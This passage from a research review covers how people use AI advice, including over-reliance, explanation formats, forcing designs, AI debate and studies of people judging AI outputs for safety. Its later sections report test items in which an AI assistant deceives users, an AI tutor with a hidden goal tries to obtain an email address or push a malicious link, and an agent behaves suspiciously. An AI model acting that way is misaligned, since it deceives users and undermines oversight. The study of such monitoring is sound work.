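This exceeds 45.8 when p is above about 0.36. A chatbot that solved only 40 percent of the puzzles, fewer than people solve alone, would still have raised their average slightly, partly because people often ignored it and partly because many would have given the same wrong answers without it. The estimate assumes that people would treat a better or worse chatbot in the same way and that its errors fall on puzzles at random, but real errors may cluster on questions that people can't check.

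The third experiment, with 450 participants, suggests that people can get better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share rejecting its wrong answers rose from 20 to 42 percent, and the share following its right answers rose from 88 to 92 percent. This raises d′, the measure of discrimination used for the confirmation tree, from about 0.3 to 1.2.

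The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered. Participants also became much better at solving the puzzles without the chatbot, going from 42 to 64 percent, and someone who can solve a puzzle can easily spot a wrong answer to it. Even so, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their score by about 18 points, to 46 percent.

### When it is rational to stop looking

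The people in these experiments might have done better by thinking harder or checking more, but both take effort, and someone who weighs that effort correctly may still make worse decisions with advice than without it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this with a model of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how reliable the AI is, sees its advice, and then chooses how much more information to gather before deciding. They judge the decision by its payoff, without subtracting the effort of gathering the information.

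In the simplest case, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may have a mild illness, a severe illness or a condition that treatment makes worse. Leaving a patient untreated scores zero. The table applies this case to 100 patients. The numbers treated come from the model's formulas and are rounded.

| Condition | Patients | Payoff from treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
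|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30 | +1 | 13 | 0 |
| Made worse by treatment | 60 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe illness | 10 | +3 | 9 | 10 |

Without an AI, the doctor orders tests, which find most of the severe cases and some of the mild ones. The treatments add 36 points in total and the tests subtract 24, which leaves 12.

The AI identifies every severe case without error and gives no information about the other patients. The doctor treats the ten patients it identifies, for 30 points. Among the other 90, two-thirds have the condition that treatment makes worse, and finding a mild case earns only one point. Further tests would lose more points than they gain, so the doctor stops testing and treats nobody else. The doctor's score, after deductions for testing, rises from 12 points to 30, but the value of the treatments falls by nearly 18 percent. Patients with mild illness go untreated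 because the doctor no longer has a reason to look for them.

Whether this counts as harm depends on whose effort or money the tests use. If the doctor spends the saved effort on other patients, 24 points of effort may well be worth more than six points of treatment, but if the hospital only saves money, the patients are worse off.

Chen and colleagues also prove that advice can't cause this harm when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. This holds for any actions and payoffs and for a broad class of information costs. With three or more states, a harmful signal may exist. If one does, decisions can get worse before they get better as the advice becomes steadily more informative, because weak advice can discourage people from doing their own search without being good enough to replace it. The proof shows only that the loss is possible, and the researchers chose the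 numbers to produce it.

The result also shows a problem with measuring advice by the information it adds. Complementary information value starts from the person's unaided decision. If the advice arrives before the person has finished looking, they never make that decision, and some of the information it would have contained is lost. The radiologists who looked less at cancers the AI had cleared fit this pattern, but eye movements can't show whether someone is saving effort sensibly or has stopped paying attention.

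### Counting the same evidence twice

People can double-count evidence even if they search just as hard as before. The doctor in an earlier example took an AI's 80 percent as independent support for their own 80 percent. This made the doctor too confident but would not have changed the decision. With several clues, double counting can also reverse a decision.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients are ill, and the doctor has three independent clues about each one. The scan is right 80 percent of the time, the blood test 70 percent and a symptom 55 percent, for ill and healthy patients alike. These accuracies correspond to odds of 4 to 1 for the scan, about 2.33 to 1 for the blood test and about 1.22 to 1 for the symptom. Odds from independent clues multiply, so even when the blood test and the symptom both contradict the scan, their combined odds are only about 2.85 to 1 (2.33 × 1.22), less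 than the scan's 4 to 1. The doctor should therefore always follow the scan, which is right 80 percent of the time.

Now the doctor gets an AI and wrongly treats its verdict as new evidence:

- If the AI only repeats the symptom, it is right 55 percent of the time. Counting the symptom twice brings the evidence against the scan to at most 2.33 × 1.22 × 1.22 = 3.49. The scan still wins, and the doctor is still right 80 percent of the time.
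- If the AI only repeats the blood test, it is right 70 percent of the time. Counting the blood test twice gives 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which outweighs the scan and the symptom combined, at 4.89. The doctor now always follows the blood test and is right only 70 percent of the time.

The more accurate AI lowers the doctor's accuracy by ten points, although neither AI has told the doctor anything new.

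Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this can happen in general. They use the logarithm of the odds, known as the log-likelihood ratio, because it turns multiplication into addition. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Positive evidence favors "yes" and negative evidence favors "no." A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and a trust of 0.5 gives it half. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In this model, an AI can make such a person less accurate only if

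overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

and the AI is also weak enough compared with the person. Someone who trusts the AI fully is at risk once more than half its clues are old news. Someone with a trust of 0.5 is safe until the overlap passes 75 percent. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who doesn't notice the overlap.

The losses in this model are small. In one case, a person is right 76 percent of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and shares 90 percent of its clues. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50 to about 65 percent, the person's accuracy with its help falls from 76.0 to 75.1 percent. It returns to 76 percent once the AI's accuracy reaches about 74 percent. The doctor lost much more because a single shared clue was strong enough to change the decision, whereas Kong and colleagues assume that the evidence varies smoothly.

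### When people trust the AI too little

Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people and included only cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

Estimated trust was 0.285, meaning people gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double counting could hurt only if the overlap were above about 86 percent, and the estimated overlap was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The AI's help raised people's accuracy from 61 to 82 percent, but trusting GPT-4o more would have raised it further. GPT-4o alone was right 88 percent of the time, while people using it were right 85 percent of the time. When their own answer differed from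 GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o in 70 percent of cases. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of those cases and raised accuracy to nearly 88 percent.

The same rule did 1.4 points worse than real people when the adviser was Llama. The rule used only the person's confidence and how often the AI got each question right. People could also read what the AI had written, and Kong and colleagues think this helped them judge its answers. If so, people were telling good advice from bad by its content, at least with the weaker model.

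This under-reliance matches the data behind the confirmation tree, where people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34 percent of the time. It seems to conflict with the film and puzzle experiments, in which people readily gave up their own judgment. The order in which people answered and saw the AI's answer may explain much of the difference. People in ChatBench had already committed to an answer, while people in the film and puzzle experiments could see the AI's answer before giving their own. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion best, but many of the film participants probably had no opinion yet, so his explanation would not apply to them. The studies also differed in their tasks and in how good the AI was, so comparing them can't establish that the order was responsible.

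### Mistakes that people can check

People do better when they can compare advice with something else. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court grants a default judgment to the side that sued when the other side never responds. Court staff are supposed to check that the company suing has met a list of legal requirements, but they have about four minutes per case. The researchers found defects serious enough to rule out any judgment in 4 percent of 188 cases that the court had granted.

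Their AI assistant checks seven requirements, such as whether the documents support the claimed date of the last payment. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", quotes the passage in the file it relies on, and links to the page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave them 12 cases each.

Across the seven requirements, students alone were right an average of about 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent, and students with the assistant 94 percent. The gain of about five points over students alone was statistically significant, but the one-point lead over the assistant alone was not. Students with the assistant were also 26 percent faster. Their confidence rose by only two points out of 100, which could be due to chance. In the film experiment, confidence rose by 36 to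 46 points while accuracy fell.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On some requirements that it got wrong, students without it gave the right answer more often than students with it, so some over-reliance remained. The gains from accepting its correct recommendations were larger than these losses. The students had ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff get, and hurried staff might check fewer quotations. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked judgment, which is too few to show how reliably people would catch such defects.

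Experts can sometimes spot errors even in matters of opinion. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score, and they rated a sound score above a planted error about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unchanged, seeing the AI's view reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 points to 0.73. That improvement may be overstated, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Both results also come from experts who had already scored each video themselves and been told to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them.

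In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks missed. People readily noticed the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. A test of how well people supervise an AI therefore has to include errors that cause no visible failure, since people who catch all the visible ones may still approve faulty work.

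## Which forms of advice make people reason better

An AI system can present the same output in many forms. A fact-checking system can label a claim false, add that it is 80 percent confident, explain its reasoning, or just show the sources it found. If people make mistakes because of how they receive advice, a better form should help without any change to the AI. Most forms that researchers have tried change how often people follow the AI, but don't make them much better at telling when to follow it.

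### Confidence scores and explanations

Seeing an AI's reasons should help people spot the bad ones. In early experiments, people did better with explained advice than alone, but that doesn't show that the explanations improved their reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people copy it would have raised their scores.

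A fairer test used an AI about as accurate as its 1,626 participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

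On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and people learned to discount it. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group that saw explanations was no more accurate.

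Explanations from newer language models can do more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten law school questions each, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
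| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's own explanation did better whether the AI was right or wrong, and their accuracy was higher than the AI's 60 percent. But each group had only 20 people. The paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

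The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The difference may come from how easily people can check an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Readers can look for the faulty step in a written argument about a logic question, while a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve. Berger and colleagues found in their reanalysis that pairing explanations with feedback was beneficial,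 which fits the same idea because feedback also lets people find out that an explanation was wrong.

Explanations can also lead people to neglect what only they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same information on each candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Everyone decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation.

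The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 points among those who also saw a short version of its reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a long version. People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, although they knew it lacked the most important fact. The difference in accuracy gains is small, and the task followed an artificial formula, but neither answering first nor knowing what the AI lacked prevented the smaller gains.

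### Evidence without a verdict

Different forms of advice are hard to compare because they usually contain different information. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) points out that people may do better with one kind of explanation because of a fact it happens to include. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one fact-checking AI and showed each group of people different parts of its output, so they knew exactly what each group was missing.

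The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given real users. Trained fact-checkers had already judged whether each sentence was accurate. The fact-checking AI, based on the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

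The researchers first had 475 people check the sentences without the AI's help. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6 percent, and the AI 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy, which is complementarity without anyone taking advice. The researchers picked the 62 percent cutoff on the same sentences they used to score it, so the 89.3 percent may be slightly too high.

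The next step was to help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw either no help or one of nine versions of the AI's output. Three of the ten show the pattern:

| What people saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
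| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure follows from the others in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score also made people do significantly worse when the AI was wrong, but the effect of a bare verdict was not statistically significant.

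Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine forms compared, one result at that level could easily be luck, but it has a plausible explanation. The AI may find useful sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, so people who see only the sources get the useful part of its work. Search results without the quotations made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from choosing the passages.

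Jain and colleagues also offered people a bonus equal to their hourly wage for getting at least 80 percent right, but this did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the reasoning and verdicts.

The researchers then repeated the evidence-only version with more people to get enough votes per sentence. Their majority vote was now right on 84.5 percent of the difficult sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But this run was open to people from the earlier experiments, so some participants had already practiced.

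A third round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. People without help were now right on 74.1 percent of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3. The system reached 90.3 percent with their votes and 90.5 percent when people saw evidence, so evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing people everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Advice that helps beginners can therefore become useless or harmful as the same group gains practice. Some of the two-point gain credited to evidence probably came from practice.

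Other experiments also find modest benefits from leaving out the AI's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, in which the person proposes an answer and the AI supplies evidence about it. This raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with giving a recommendation and an explanation, but it slightly increased under-reliance.

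Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy from giving people evidence instead of a recommendation. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. An AI that was right 70 percent of the time gave some of them only a recommendation and others only evidence to explore. People given only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation, and their Brier scores were no better.

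The two groups did make different kinds of errors. Recommendations made people more willing to report a theme, as measured by the bias value c from the confirmation tree analysis. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller regard the shift as a hidden bias, because an investigator who needs less evidence to declare a match will accuse more innocent people. But people without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether the shift is harmful depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there.

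### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

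When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those with one of the three forcing designs. People with no AI were right 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference, with 57 percent right compared with 56, because people also resisted more good advice, which mostly cancelled the gain. By rough arithmetic from these averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing design were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

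Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing helped people high in the trait more, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right from 2 to 11 percent among people high in the trait and from 3 to 6 percent among the others, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained about equally, from 8 to 29 percent among people high in the trait and from 9 to 26 percent among the others.

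People found the forcing designs more complex. They also said they trusted them slightly less and would like to use them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Picking a design by user ratings could therefore leave people more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

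Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, for example when doctors get so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

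Requiring people to answer first can also make them less accurate when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first. Others wrote their own assessment, then received the AI's opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and differed. Graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the AI first averaged 85 percent and those who answered first averaged 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages were higher than the 75 percent doctors scored before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

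The AI on its own scored at least as well as either group, so doctors had little to lose by relying on it. In the film experiment, where the AI was nearly always wrong, the same readiness to follow it was disastrous. Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem specific to chatbots. They had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. Asking people to answer first protects their judgment from the AI, but if they then show their answer to a chatbot, its response may just reflect what they said.

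### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also point to a problem by asking a question. Suppose someone reads that a town hired more police and crime fell, so the police must have caused the fall. An AI could explain that the two events may be unrelated, or it could ask whether crime also fell in towns that hired nobody. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI gave feedback as questions instead of direct explanations.

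This is encouraging for the philosophers who want to build a Socratic adviser, but spotting a flaw in a short statement is a narrow task. The question about other towns also contains a strong hint, which the AI can give only if it has already found the flaw. An AI that misjudges an argument will ask about the wrong thing, so a full test would have to include misleading questions, just as tests of explanations include wrong answers.

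### Arguments for both sides

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't settle the question alone decides between them. The researchers hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people as debaters, many of them from a university debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, although debaters could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one expert argued for an answer that was right half the time. The judge's score rewarded accuracy and speed:

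judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who would give the right answer 80 percent therefore gained from another round only if it raised that figure to about 83.

Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference in accuracy disappeared. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

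A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with a single AI advocate and 60 percent with neither. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy, but making a lone advocate more persuasive reduced it.

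These experiments compare debate with an advocate who is wrong half the time, much more often than most AI advice is, so they don't show that two opposed AIs are better than one that honestly gives its best answer. The judges also couldn't look anything up, so they depended on the debaters for every fact.

Later studies did not use a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. The benefit was largest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single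 advocate ended at about 50 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but people started below chance, and with roughly a hundred judges in the group, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing between two answers.

Jain and colleagues included a debate among their ten conditions, but it didn't help. People who saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" were right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for people without help. The debate didn't mislead people when the AI's own verdict was wrong or help them when it was right. They had twice as much to read as anyone else and may have ignored the arguments. The AI also had no training in arguing for a given side. And unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, these people could search the web, so the debate gave them less new information.

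Debate may help judges more by showing them both sides' information than by letting the sides rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that an AI judge was just as accurate after one round, when neither side had yet been able to reply, as after two. If the same is true of people, a balanced selection of evidence might give them most of the benefit of a debate with less reading.

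### When caution pays

Forms that protect people from bad advice usually also make them use less of the good advice, so whether they help depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a cautious form lowers people's accuracy by r points when the AI is right and raises it by w points when the AI is wrong. It improves accuracy overall only if

AI's accuracy < w ÷ (w + r)

In the meal experiment, forcing lowered performance by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI was right less than about 79 percent of the time. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, close to that limit, so the overall gain was small. In the fact-checking study, leaving out the reasoning and verdicts lowered performance by about 7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 19 when the AI was wrong, which gives a limit of about 74 percent.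 Evidence alone was therefore the better choice on the difficult sentences, where the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time. These limits assume that people would respond the same way to a more or less accurate AI, which is doubtful given the effect of practice.

Another drawback of cautious advice is that it takes more time. Benk and Miller's participants took about two-thirds longer without a recommendation, and in the fact-checking study people took longer with every form of help than they did working alone. A clinic or court with a fixed number of staff would have to decide which cases deserve the extra time.

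The AI's confidence could be used to choose which form of advice to show. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI was also more accurate than the people it was helping, whatever they were shown, so the most accurate option was to let the AI judge them alone.

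## Whether human judgment still adds anything as AI improves

As AI improves, letting it judge alone may give the most accurate results on more and more questions. If an AI is right whenever a person is right, improving the person's reasoning can't improve any decision they make together, and someone who cares only about results should look at the AI's accuracy. Studying people who check AI outputs is one way to find out whether AI has reached that point. Developers use human judgments to catch false, deceptive or dangerous outputs, which keep getting longer and harder to check.

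### What people get right and AI gets wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, people judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously during a task, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as a committee's answer.

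The committees were right on 62.5 percent of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models, was right on 65.3 percent. The committees and the AI often failed on different items, which Shi and colleagues describe with two measures:

- opportunity = share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong
- risk = share of items on which the human is wrong and the AI is right

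The opportunity was 12.7 percent and the risk 15.5 percent. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would therefore raise the more accurate side's 65.3 percent by 12.7 points, to 78.0 percent. This gain is always the smaller of opportunity and risk, because the chooser adds only the items that the less accurate side alone gets right.

A perfect chooser already knows who is right, so we shouldn't expect any real method to reach 78.0 percent. The room for improvement is also larger than on typical tasks, because Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which both people and AI make mistakes. They most often rejected a dataset because AI was already almost perfect on it. In one rejected test, on spotting backdoors in code, a model was right 95.8 percent of the time, which leaves people at most 4.2 points to add. They also accepted datasets with up to 10 percent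 of labels wrong, and a wrong label can make a human mistake look like a correction of the AI.

### How an average can hide a loss

Help from an AI can change which items people get right without changing how many. Shi and colleagues therefore split human accuracy into accuracy on the items the AI gets right and accuracy on the items it gets wrong. The opportunity depends only on the items it gets wrong:

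opportunity = share of items the AI gets wrong × human accuracy on those items

Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without the AI's confidence.

| | Share of items | Committee right without help | Committee right with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| AI wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
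| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The percentages for items the AI got right can be calculated from the others. The help seems to have made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which fell by less than a percentage point. The opportunity, however, fell from 12.7 to 7.1 percent, and a perfect chooser would now reach only 72.4 percent. People are less useful for checking the AI when they make the same mistakes it does.

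In another version, Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work.

One item shows how people could choose the wrong answer even after seeing the right one. A user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend," and the assistant chose "statistically less likely," which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. The three raters with candidate answers saw arguments for both verdicts,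 and two of them chose "not deceptive."

These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the loss. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The AI helpers also couldn't search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the datasets. One of those was a set of factual questions, where accuracy with candidate answers fell by 26 points, perhaps partly because the helper was weaker. A causal effect is still plausible, because a chatbot's wrong answers clearly lowered people's accuracy in Shaw and Nave's randomized puzzle experiment.

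### Finding the cases where people are right

To use the opportunity, someone has to know when to side with the people. Shi and colleagues tested rules that choose between the committee and the AI, mostly by comparing their confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sides alone. Even this overstates the rules' performance, because the researchers picked the best ones using the test results. When they pooled the test items, one rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0 percent to 68.0, while a perfect rule would have reached 79.1.

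Sonnet's confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It was also confident in some of its worst mistakes. In 39 cases involving unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the human committee got it right, and the rule that compared confidence chose Sonnet's answer every time.

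These cases will probably become harder to find as AI improves. Suppose people's unaided accuracy stays at 76.2 percent on items the AI gets right and 36.7 percent on items it gets wrong, while the AI itself gets better:

| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | When only one side is right, how often it is the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 15% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 23.6% | 1.5% |

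Without a very good reason, siding with a person against an AI that is right 99 percent of the time will almost always replace a right answer with a wrong one. Always choosing correctly between the two would still fix about 3,700 errors in a million decisions, which could matter a great deal if some of those errors were sabotage. This estimate is crude, because people may find a better AI's errors easier or harder to spot.

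### When the AI is well ahead

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less to gain from human judgment on a set of 1,886 questions, where the AI had a larger lead. On the 952 questions used for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time and human majorities 49.9 percent, and the opportunity was 8.9 percent. The best rule for choosing between their answers reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The two studies used different questions and models, so the smaller opportunity isn't evidence of a trend over time.

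Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. On the 46 test questions the AI got right, this raised individual accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

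Unlike Shi and colleagues' raters, Xu and colleagues' raters did not do worse when the AI was wrong. This may be because Shi and colleagues also included questions on which the AI was confidently wrong, while an uncertain AI may be more likely to list the right answer as its second choice. Only 46 of Xu and colleagues' raters saw two answers, so the difference between the studies needs more testing.

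People did have particular strengths. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, they noticed attempts to get a researcher's email address that GPT-5-mini missed, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links that they overlooked. Shi and colleagues later used patterns like these to instruct a language model that sent each question to people or to an AI. On average, this did no better than using the AI alone, so the patterns did not carry over well to new datasets.

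Dividing up the work could also hide what people were supposed to look for. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each item into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. The model turned one conversation, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method's final answer was wrong on all 17 deception items in the test.

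### Checking an answer after seeing it

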